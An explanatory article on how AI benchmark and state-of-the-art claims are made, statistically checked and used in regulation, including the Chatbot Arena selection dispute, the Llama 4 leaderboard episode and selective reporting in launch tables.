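# How "state of the art" claims about AI are made, checked and used in regulation

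## What a state-of-the-art claim says and who uses it

In artificial intelligence (AI), the state of the art (SOTA) is the best result known on a given task at a given date. The term also covers the claim to hold that result. Developers make such claims when they release new systems, usually backing them with scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a groove in a surface served as a fixed point for measuring heights.

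*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases from 2025 and found that developers highlighted at least one benchmark in 112 of them. Researchers use benchmark scores to judge methods, companies consult them before buying, and the European Union has written benchmarks into its AI law.

### The parts of a claim

Suppose a company releases a model and announces: "Our model leads on test T with 81%." The example is invented. To check a claim like it, a reader would need something closer to this:

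> System X scored 81% on version V of test T, run in harness H at reasoning effort E with n attempts per task, against rivals Y, on date D.

The announcement supplies the test and the score. "Our model" and "leads" are vague, and the rest is missing.

It can even be unclear which system a claim describes. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The two products could well score differently on a test with questions in those fields.

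The 81% is an average. If test T has 500 questions, the model answered 405 of them correctly. Most readers want to know something broader, such as how the model would do on similar questions it hasn't seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify inferring this from the average. The questions must be independent of the model, so the developer cannot have trained on them. They must be independent random draws from one population of questions. And there must be enough of them for the average to be close to the model's average across that whole population. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, but the margin of error may then grow and the test may need more questions.

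A claim about "coding" or "reasoning" in general goes even further. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the logic as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. One assumption behind a general claim is that the test represents the whole ability, and no number of test questions can establish that.

Versions matter because the makers of some tests, such as the programming test LiveCodeBench, replace the questions over time. Some developers cited such tests without a date, so Baack and colleagues had to work out the version from the model's release date and from footnotes.

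The harness is the software around a model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory handling, retries and limits. The same questions are easier for a model if its harness lets it search the web. Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much a model computes before it answers. The number of attempts can also change a score substantially. If a system has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent try, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five tries, so a best-of-five score is not comparable to a single-attempt score.

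These settings also cost money. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, at maximum effort the model took about 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. It ranked last of 73 models on cost. A buyer would want to know both rankings, but a claim that the model "leads" leaves out the one on cost.

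A claim that a system "leads" also needs a baseline, the system, method or group of people that the new result is compared with. In a product launch, the baselines are usually competitors' models and the developer's own previous model. The date matters because the frontier, meaning the most capable systems available at a given date, keeps moving, and a lead can be lost by the next month.

Some claims also leave out the test. In the description attached to its launch page for search engines and social networks to display, Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 with "a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences" without naming a test, rival or setting. The page itself has a section on performance, but someone who sees only the link will not see it.

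### From the developer's run to the policy paper

A claim begins with the developer's own test runs. Benchmarks are fairly cheap and quick to run, so companies can use them throughout development. When a company releases a model, it publishes a launch table of the model's scores. Baack and colleagues think the highlighted tests are unlikely to reflect everything a company runs internally, and describe them as a curated subset that shows off the model's strengths against its competitors. Companies will also spend money to get a high score. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get one on ARC-AGI, a test made of abstract puzzles.

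Baack and colleagues summarise research on how journalists handle company claims, and the findings are mixed. Nielsen found that coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their statements at face value. Magalhães and Smit were less critical of the AI coverage they read in an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper, where reporters treated AI's impact as inevitable but its course as open to dispute.

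A news item can keep most of a claim's conditions. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) covered a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their benchmark scores. (Elo is a rating scale borrowed from chess.) The item gave the number of tasks (55), the scores of two other Claude models and the margins of error. It also warned that the leaderboard does not show when Fable was evaluated.

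Other organisations combine many benchmark scores into a single number, called a capability index, such as Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. An index saves readers from comparing dozens of tables, but they learn less from it about performance on any particular task. Eriksson and colleagues write that benchmarks will also help to determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

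The people along this route want different things from the number. Investors want a sign of which company is ahead. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that chief executives now recite to shareholders their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Media coverage of a startup's research sometimes attracts investors too, according to *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), which draws on Lipton's own dealings with them.

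Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners in research, product development and policy for *More than Marketing?*, a study of how people use benchmarks at work. Participants in all three fields used scores to compare models. Academics generally thought public benchmarks were good enough for tracking research progress. People in product and policy work often found them inadequate for making decisions, even when their own organisation had built the test. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. Nineteen interviews, all in the United States, cannot show how common these attitudes are, but they do explain why the scores published at a model's launch are seldom enough to persuade a buyer.

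Regulators have the least freedom to work around a score they distrust. A product team can run a pilot, but Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist who also worked on the interview study, argues in *Compass and certificate* that a regulator often cannot, because it must either demand standardised evidence beforehand or act after the harm. Companies also optimise for whatever threshold the rule sets. Koyejo separates two uses of a score. Developers use it as a compass to judge whether they are heading in a useful direction, and a mistake wastes some training. As a certificate, it is supposed to show that a system is good enough to release, and a mistake usually harms people who had no part in the measurement.

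### How the top score became the goal

Researchers shared test data long before they used it to compete. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of shared test data in 1959, in a doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and sent his dataset to colleagues by post. Few followed him at first. AI researchers of the 1960s promised machine translation and object recognition within a few years, and in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer.

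Funders had trouble telling whether the research was working. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered "patient money" from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which came without required deliverables. Researchers presented toy demonstrations, and the measure of success was how much the demonstrations amazed the audience.

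The remedy was the Common Task Framework. Raji, Bender, Paullada and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe its elements as public training data, enrolled competitors working on the same task, and a referee who scores their entries. The competitors had not seen the data used for scoring, which made it harder to win by memorising answers. Frederick Jelinek, who worked on speech recognition at IBM, promoted the framework from the mid-1980s, and DARPA's sponsorship spread it.

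In 1987, the most advanced AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods on DARPA's first speech-to-text benchmark. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), that result helped bring on a long slump in AI funding.

Researchers had long split their data into a training part and a testing part. According to Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), many groups began to reuse the same split in the late 1980s so that they could compare results directly. The best-known contest built on this idea was ImageNet, an image-classification competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. An eight-layer neural network won by a wide margin in 2012 and started the deep-learning boom. By then, beating the best previous score had become the main way to justify a new method. Freiesleben and Zezulka, taking the phrase from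 Hardt, call this the "iron rule" of machine learning.

Some language researchers in the 2023 interviews regretted DARPA's turn after 2001 to "show me the metrics", while others said that shared benchmarks had brought people together to exchange ideas.

Researchers warned about the rule itself early on. In 2009 Armstrong and colleagues found that papers on information retrieval kept comparing themselves with the same weak baselines, so the many improvements they reported added up to little. In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt described a starker case, in which researchers had credited a series of gains to new neural network designs. When Melis and colleagues tuned all the competing designs with equal care, a type of network hardly modified since 1997 performed best. The reported scores may have been accurate, but the explanation for them was wrong, and it misled anyone who adopted the new designs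 because of those scores.

Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that rapid progress had created an attitude that "strong results excuse weak arguments". They also suspected that reviewers felt they had little choice but to accept papers with good numerical results. D. Sculley and colleagues warned of a "winner's curse", in which rising scores hide a lack of scientific understanding. Raji and colleagues objected to presenting a few benchmarks as measures of general ability.

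Lipton and Steinhardt themselves offered a counterargument to these criticisms. The neural network that won ImageNet in 2012 combined several techniques that had not been tested separately, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. But the improvement was so large, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for a more thorough paper was perhaps not worthwhile.

These warnings were about academic papers. Baack and colleagues find that press releases and company blog posts, rather than peer-reviewed articles, now largely define the state of the art, for researchers as well as the public. Speed is one likely reason, since the main AI conferences take five to six months from submission to publication and few companies would hold back a product's scores that long. Peer review missed some problems, as Lipton and Steinhardt's examples show, but a company can publish a blog post without any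 review.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

If the critics are right, it is odd that the field advanced so quickly. Hardt has spent years on this puzzle, and Princeton University Press published his book on it, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, in October 2026. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase Quanta Magazine quoted in an interview with him that month.

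An essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists the criticisms of benchmarks (gaming, narrow goals, bias, exploitation of annotators, an advantage for big companies) and concedes that they are all true. By the textbook, benchmarking should also have failed. Statisticians advise researchers to lock a test set away, because people who keep adjusting their models to the same test will eventually fit its quirks. Machine-learning researchers instead published their test sets online and competed on them for years.

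Hardt answers that model rankings carried over from one dataset to another, but accuracy scores did not, even between similar datasets. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, mostly ranked in the same order on ImageNet, and ImageNet's order carried over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of noisy web images, and found the same order when they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. Koyejo points to a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models stayed almost exactly the same.

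In the ImageNet years, the word "leads" in a claim like "our model leads on test T with 81%" would therefore have been more reliable than the 81%, which would have described test T and little else, though to an outsider the percentage seems the hard fact. Koyejo cautions, rightly it seems, that the 2019 result proves rankings can hold on a new test but doesn't prove they always will.

Hardt doubts that benchmarks will be as reliable for language models as they were for earlier models. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, so outsiders cannot know how much of a model's training data resembles the test, and a worse model may score higher because it trained on more such material. He proposes training every model further on the same task-specific data before testing it. This requires the tester to have permission to train the model, which a company that keeps its model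 closed need not give.

Combining many tasks into one ranking creates a separate problem, which Hardt compares to designing a voting system. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking becomes to irrelevant changes. For example, adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models.

He considers the shortage of competent examiners the most serious threat. As models become more capable than the people who grade them, researchers use other models as judges, and those judges favour their own output. Statistical methods can correct some of this bias using a small number of human-checked answers. But when the new model is at least as good as its judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would, so most of the expensive human checking is still needed.

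## Checking whether the lead exceeds chance

Suppose the invented claim is "our model leads on test T with 81%" and the best rival scored 79.4%. On a test of 500 tasks, that lead is eight tasks. Another 500 tasks of the same kind might have given a lead of 20 tasks or put the rival ahead. A reader can use the two scores and the number of tasks to estimate how much the lead would vary by chance.

### The margin of error on a score

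Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, sets out the arithmetic for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He observes that developers print the top score in bold but do not necessarily test whether the lead is statistically significant. Like Freiesleben and Zezulka, he treats a test's questions as random draws from a larger pool, so the margin of error describes how far a model's score on the test is likely to be from its score on the whole pool.

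Count each question as 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. If the model would get a share p of the pool right, the result on one random question has variance p(1 − p). Adding up n independent questions multiplies the variance by n. Dividing the total by n to get an average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is the square root of that:

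SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 81% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.81 × 0.19/500) = 0.0175, or about 1.75 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 77.6% to 84.4%.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Short tests therefore have large standard errors. AIME'24, a popular test built from an American school mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. A score of 50% on it has a standard error of 9 points.

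### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

A lead is the difference between two scores, and both have errors. If the two systems had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is 2.5 points in the example. A reader can calculate this from a launch table alone. The result is usually too large, though, because both systems took the same test, and an easy batch of questions would have raised both scores.

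A paired comparison removes that shared luck by looking at the tasks one at a time. Say system A alone solves 40 of the 500 tasks and system B alone solves 32. They both solve or both fail the other 428, which therefore cannot separate them. Give each task +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average is (40 − 32)/500 = 0.016, the lead of 1.6 points. The average of the squares is 72/500 = 0.144. Subtracting the square of the lead gives a variance of 0.1437, and so:

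SE = √(0.1437/500) = 0.017, or 1.7 points

A may well be the better system, but 500 tasks are too few to tell. Its lead is smaller than the lead's standard error, and the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to +4.9 points. Two equally good systems would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than a third of the time. With the same 72 disagreements, A would have needed to win 45 and lose 27, a lead of 3.6 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level. A lead of 1.6 points would be significant on a test of about 2,200 tasks.

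A larger lead can be weaker evidence that one model is better. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model's 2.5-point lead on 5,000 mathematics problems is statistically significant, but the other model's 3.1-point lead on 164 programming tasks is not.

The trouble with the paired method is that a table of scores does not contain the 40 and the 32. Miller asks developers to publish the paired standard error, or at least the correlation r between two models' results on individual questions. A reader can then compute the paired error as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B). In the example r is 0.55. (Item response models go further and estimate the difficulty of every question along with the ability of every system.)

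### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula assumes that questions are independent, but many tests have related ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. When Miller allowed for this on results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, it nearly doubled.

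Language models also pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 tasks, where averaging reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

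Published error bars may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical testing pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that is right, a reported standard error of 1 point should be between about 1.7 and 2.5 points.

### Rankings that change with the seed

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. On AIME'24 and on AMC'23, which has 40 questions, scores varied so much between runs that one run was not enough to rank models of similar ability.

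The paper's text says scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but in its final results those for AIME'24 mostly lie between 2 and 8. The lower figures are more plausible. If a model answers 30 questions independently, its score cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

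Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, also shifted accuracy by up to 15 points. The same model's score on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters with different hardware. Switching between two harnesses did not change one model's score but lowered another's by 4.5 points, though the authors describe such effects as generally small.

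Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published methods under one set-up, using ten random seeds on the small tests and tuning the settings for each model. Several research groups had started from the same model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The original model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but in the re-test the three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and none was significantly better than the original. Two other models improved on AIME'24, but their gains mostly did not carry over to the 2025 exam. Only DeepScaleR, which averaged 37.0% on AIME'24, had solid gains across the tests.

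In the re-test, models trained on worked solutions from stronger models kept their gains, including on the newer exam. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains when it started from cruder base models. The problem with the other claims was mostly that they relied on small tests and few runs, and it was worst where the true effects were smallest.

The authors recommend running small tests with at least ten seeds. Averaging over these runs deals with the randomness in a model's answers, but the test still has only 30 questions, and even a thousand runs would not show how the model does on others.

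### Why the best of several tries overstates ability

Repeated runs help only if the developer reports their average. If the scores from ten runs of one system scatter around its true ability with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their average is a fair estimate of that ability, but the highest score is inflated by luck. For ten draws from a bell curve, the expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best run should score about 2.3 points too high. The excess is 0.8 points with two runs and 3.4 with 50.

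A developer who publishes its best run out of ten next to an equally good rival's only run can therefore expect a lead of 2.3 points from nothing, more than the 1.6 points in the example above. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. It is enough to try ten prompts, or ten late versions of a model, on the same test and keep the winner. (Measures that openly count several tries, such as pass@k or majority voting, are a different matter, provided that every system gets the same number.)

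The best-known dispute over this effect concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings on an Elo-like scale. A model rated 17 points above another would win about 52% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that developers could enter several unreleased variants of a model under false names, see the ratings in private and publish only the one they liked. Meta had 27 such variants on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had ten between January and March. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers work at Cohere,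 which makes competing models, and they disclose that frustration with how the site treated one of Cohere's models led to the study.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment in which researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model in Chatbot Arena in March 2025 without telling its operators. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two versions that differed received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

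### The operators' reply

Arena disputed much of this. It argued that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. It was right, since a 17-point gap is unremarkable when each rating has a standard error of about 11 points. But ordinary noise is enough for Singh and colleagues' argument, because a developer who may keep the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from the noise.

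Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from picking the highest-scoring of several variants and got about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary in the same paper still gives 100 points for ten. Arena objected that such figures depend on how widely the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. With ratings as imprecise as those of the two Cohere copies, the highest-rated of 27 identical models would be expected to score about 20 points above their average. The larger simulated figure is hard to defend as a measure of luck alone, but 11 or 20 points can still change the order of closely matched models.

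Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that private tests do this. The argument is fair when the variants differ in quality, because part of the winner's higher rating is then real. New votes correct the part due to chance, provided that the site collects enough of them after release and drops the old ones from the rating.

Singh and colleagues also called private testing an undisclosed policy. Arena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer, including Cohere, could use them. In the same reply, it promised that a future version would state explicitly that everyone may test several variants. The rules were therefore public, but a developer reading them could easily have missed that they allowed this.

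Singh and colleagues also complained about how the site's data was distributed. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received around a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received under a third between them. In their experiment, training a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. The result probably does show that a developer can train a model towards the style of the site, and collecting more votes would not remove that kind of advantage.

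### The Llama 4 episode

Meta's launch that April had already shown that a high rating may come from testing a different version of a model, rather than from luck. Its entry, labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", came second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

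The operators released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection. In a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, they wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters, and they promised to update their policies. They then tested the public version, which ranked well below the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

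Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta's result came from a different model from the one people could download, and that Meta did not mention this. The article is milder than its headline, since it also says that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had used the word "experimental". Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of variants and that this one was optimised for chat.

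The mismatch between the two models is documented, but it is unclear whether Meta also gained from choosing among its 27 variants, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' ratings.

### What Arena has changed

Arena's operators have since adopted some of the critics' proposals, but not the two that most directly address selection. Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score, including those of private variants, and strictly limiting how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test as many variants as the system has capacity for, and withdraw them.

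Arena labels ratings that selection may have inflated. Since September 2025, it has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release, and it keeps the mark until enough new votes arrive. Arena had originally promised a provisional mark until a model received 2,000 new votes, but only where its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current policy applies more widely but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

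Arena responded more firmly to the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard score at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. These conditions were in force by 30 April 2026, the date of an earlier version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

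Arena has also improved how it displays uncertainty. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 it began to give more weight to contests between models that appear less often, which widened the margins of error and produced more ties. Arena now prints a "rank spread" next to each model's rank. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. A model listed first with a spread of 1 to 4 has not clearly beaten the next three.

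Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as the critics had asked. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The model had joined most of those leaderboards about three weeks earlier. Arena gave no reason for the recalculation in its changelog. The site no longer used the June ratings, so any claim that quoted them was out of date.

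### Leads that depend on a few tasks

A lead that is too large to be explained by chance can still come from a small part of the test. Many benchmarks average a model's scores over dozens of subjects or datasets, and one unusual dataset can determine which model ranks first.

In *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Oh (2026) proposes three quick checks for whether a lead exceeds chance. Oh writes that the share of abstracts claiming the state of the art is frequently more than 30% at major conferences, but the paper's own counts are a little lower. In 2025 the share was 29% across the six conferences counted, and only CVPR (computer vision, 41%) and AAAI (general AI, 36%) exceeded 30%. Oh searched for the phrase, so the count includes abstracts that only mention other people's state-of-the-art systems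 and misses claims worded differently.

The checks need only two models' scores on each of k tasks. Let δ be the leader's score minus the other model's score on one task.

| Check | Formula | The lead fails at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size | average of δ ÷ standard deviation of δ | 0.2 |
| Win rate | number of tasks with δ > 0 ÷ k | 0.6 |
| Breakdown point | fewest tasks whose removal ends the lead ÷ k | 0.2 |

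In an invented benchmark of ten tasks, the leading model wins one by 12 points, wins three by 1 point and loses six by 1 point. Its average lead is 0.9 points, which would look like a clear win in a launch table that showed only the average. The standard deviation of the gaps is 4.0, so the effect size is 0.22, which just passes. The win rate is 0.4, which fails. Removing the 12-point task puts the other model ahead, so the breakdown point is 0.1, which also fails.

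Oh applied the checks to ten leaderboards in language, vision, video, speech, tabular data and forecasting. Three of the ten are parts of one benchmark, and two are the same forecasting test with different error measures. On each leaderboard, Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models (14 for forecasting) and called a lead fragile if it failed at least one check. Of all 1,702 pairs, 52% were fragile. The rate was lower on the two language-model leaderboards, at 39% on MMLU and 44% on LiveBench, and reached 75% on one of the two forecasting measures.

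On MMLU, the only leaderboard where Oh looked at this, fragile leads were most common among the top models. Among the ten best models, 53% of leads failed a check, compared with 20% among the best 60. This is expected, since the best models tend to have similar scores, but it means the evidence is weakest where companies most want to claim a lead.

Oh argues that the cut-offs are lenient by the standards of earlier work, even if a lead with three ways to fail will often fail one. Bouthillier and colleagues, for instance, recommended that one method should have a 75% probability of beating another before anyone calls it superior, whereas Oh asks for wins on just over 60% of tasks. Oh adds that the checks catch different weaknesses, and that relaxing one of them barely lowers the failure rate.

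The last point is mostly right, but Oh overstates it. Oh writes in the main text that failure rates are above 50% on all ten leaderboards even with the most lenient cut-offs, but the appendix lists a rate of 35% on MMLU when a bare majority of wins is enough. Accepting a bare majority lowers the failure rate across all ten leaderboards combined from 52% to 49%.

The checks may be too easy to pass on benchmarks with few datasets. The speech-recognition leaderboard in the study has eight datasets, and 54% of its leads passed all three checks. Only 9% of the same pairs differed significantly on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired results. Eight datasets are too few to establish most leads, so a reader of such a table should also run the significance test.

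Adding tasks does not necessarily make a lead less fragile. When Oh cut MMLU from 57 subjects to 7, the share of fragile leads fell from 39% to 30%. Extra subjects reduce chance error, but they do not even out a model's performance if it is strong in law and weak in chemistry.

Oh accepts that an average is often good enough for someone who needs a decent model. It is less useful to someone who needs a model for a particular job. A school that wants a chemistry tutor and buys the model with the best MMLU average may get one that is poor at chemistry.

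## Checking which tests were reported

Each developer chooses which tests to include in its launch table, and that choice alone can put its model ahead in the table. In the invented example below, three models take the same six tests, and every score is accurate.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 73 | 71 |
| Web search | 72 | 70 | 66 |
| Maths | 70 | 80 | 75 |
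| Science | 74 | 78 | 73 |
| Law | 68 | 68 | 76 |
| Images | 71 | 66 | 74 |
| Average | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |

The three models have the same average across all six tests. If model A's developer leaves out maths and law, A leads by 2.5 points on the other four. Without law and images, B leads by 1.25 points, and without coding and web search, C leads by 1.5. Each developer could truthfully claim the best average on a different set of four benchmarks.

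Error bars would not reveal that tests were left out, because the models really do differ on each test. Oh's breakdown point would not help either, because it is the number of tasks a reader must remove to end a lead. Here the reader would have to add the missing tests to end the lead, and the launch table does not list them.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), opens with a table of nine tests, and GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version, has the highest score in every row. The full tables at the bottom of the page have 37 rows, only 24 of which include a rival's score. In eight of those 24, a model from Anthropic or Google beats all of OpenAI's, and none of these eight rows appears in the opening table.

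One of them is SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 solved more of these tasks "than previous models", but this was true only of OpenAI's own previous models, since Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 a week earlier. OpenAI may have had a good reason to leave this test out of the short table. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI marked the score with a note about evidence of memorisation. OpenAI also published the results on which its model lost, though many readers probably did not scroll down to them.

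A model can win most of the tests in a table without being better overall. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it beat the company's more expensive Claude Fable 5 on 8 of 13 tests (Buntz, *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks*, 2026). Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, in a summary of safety evaluations, where a company has less reason to boast. The research group Epoch AI also rated Opus 5 slightly lower on its capability index, at 159 to Fable 5's 161 (Latent Space, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). On software engineering alone, Epoch AI rated the two models equal.

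### What developers reported in 2025

Baack and colleagues examined 139 releases from 11 large developers. They listed every benchmark mentioned in the announcements, 231 in total, and classified each by what its creators say it measures. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases, and the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%.

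These figures somewhat exaggerate the difficulty of comparing models. They count each test once, but popular tests make up more of a typical launch table than rare ones do. A developer can also run a rare test on its rivals' models. Still, for most of the 231 tests, a reader could not find a result that any rival had announced for its own model.

The study cannot show why developers chose the tests they reported, because outsiders do not have the unreported scores. A company may have picked an unusual test because its model scored highest on it, or because its customers care about the kind of work the test measures. The study also leaves out model cards, the more technical documents that accompany a release, so a test missing from an announcement may still appear in the model card.

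A reader can compare a launch table with the one for the developer's previous model. If a test has disappeared, the new model may have done badly on it. But developers also move on to newer tests quickly. Of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, 71.9% had come out within the previous three years, and 28.1% came out that year. All 12 tests of strategic planning, which require a model to work out the steps towards a goal, dated from 2025. A developer that reports a test this new has few published scores to beat. It would be safer to settle the list of tests before anyone sees the results, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has committed to do for its own evaluations.

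Baack and colleagues also argue that criticism of a test hardly affects its popularity. Their example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from January 2025. More than 60% of its mentions came after a report in July that many of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. This is weak evidence, since most of a new test's mentions would fall in the second half of the year anyway.

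### The ability that a test stands for

Developers also choose which category to list a test under. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba sometimes filed it under "text". These labels are not necessarily false, since programming takes reasoning, but a company that claims a lead in reasoning may be citing the same test as one that claims a lead in coding.

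Broad labels are hardest to justify for tests of general knowledge. Baack and colleagues examined the five most popular of these tests, at least one of which appeared in 74.5% of releases. GPQA Diamond contains only chemistry (47%), physics (43%) and biology (10%) questions, and 41% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are mathematics. GPQA Diamond's creators wanted hard-to-check questions for experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, not for ranking models.

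Baack and colleagues write that all five tests focus heavily on science, technology and mathematics. Their figures support this less well for MMLU, where those subjects make up 33% of the questions and the humanities and social sciences together make up 44%.

Four of the five teams say that their tests measure reasoning more than knowledge, but none defines the difference. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam try to make models reason by using questions that a web search could not easily answer. Baack and colleagues object that this confuses scarce information with difficult thinking. An obscure fact can be very hard to find yet need no reasoning, and a model that was trained on the answer only has to recall it. A higher score on such a test therefore does not establish that a model reasons better.

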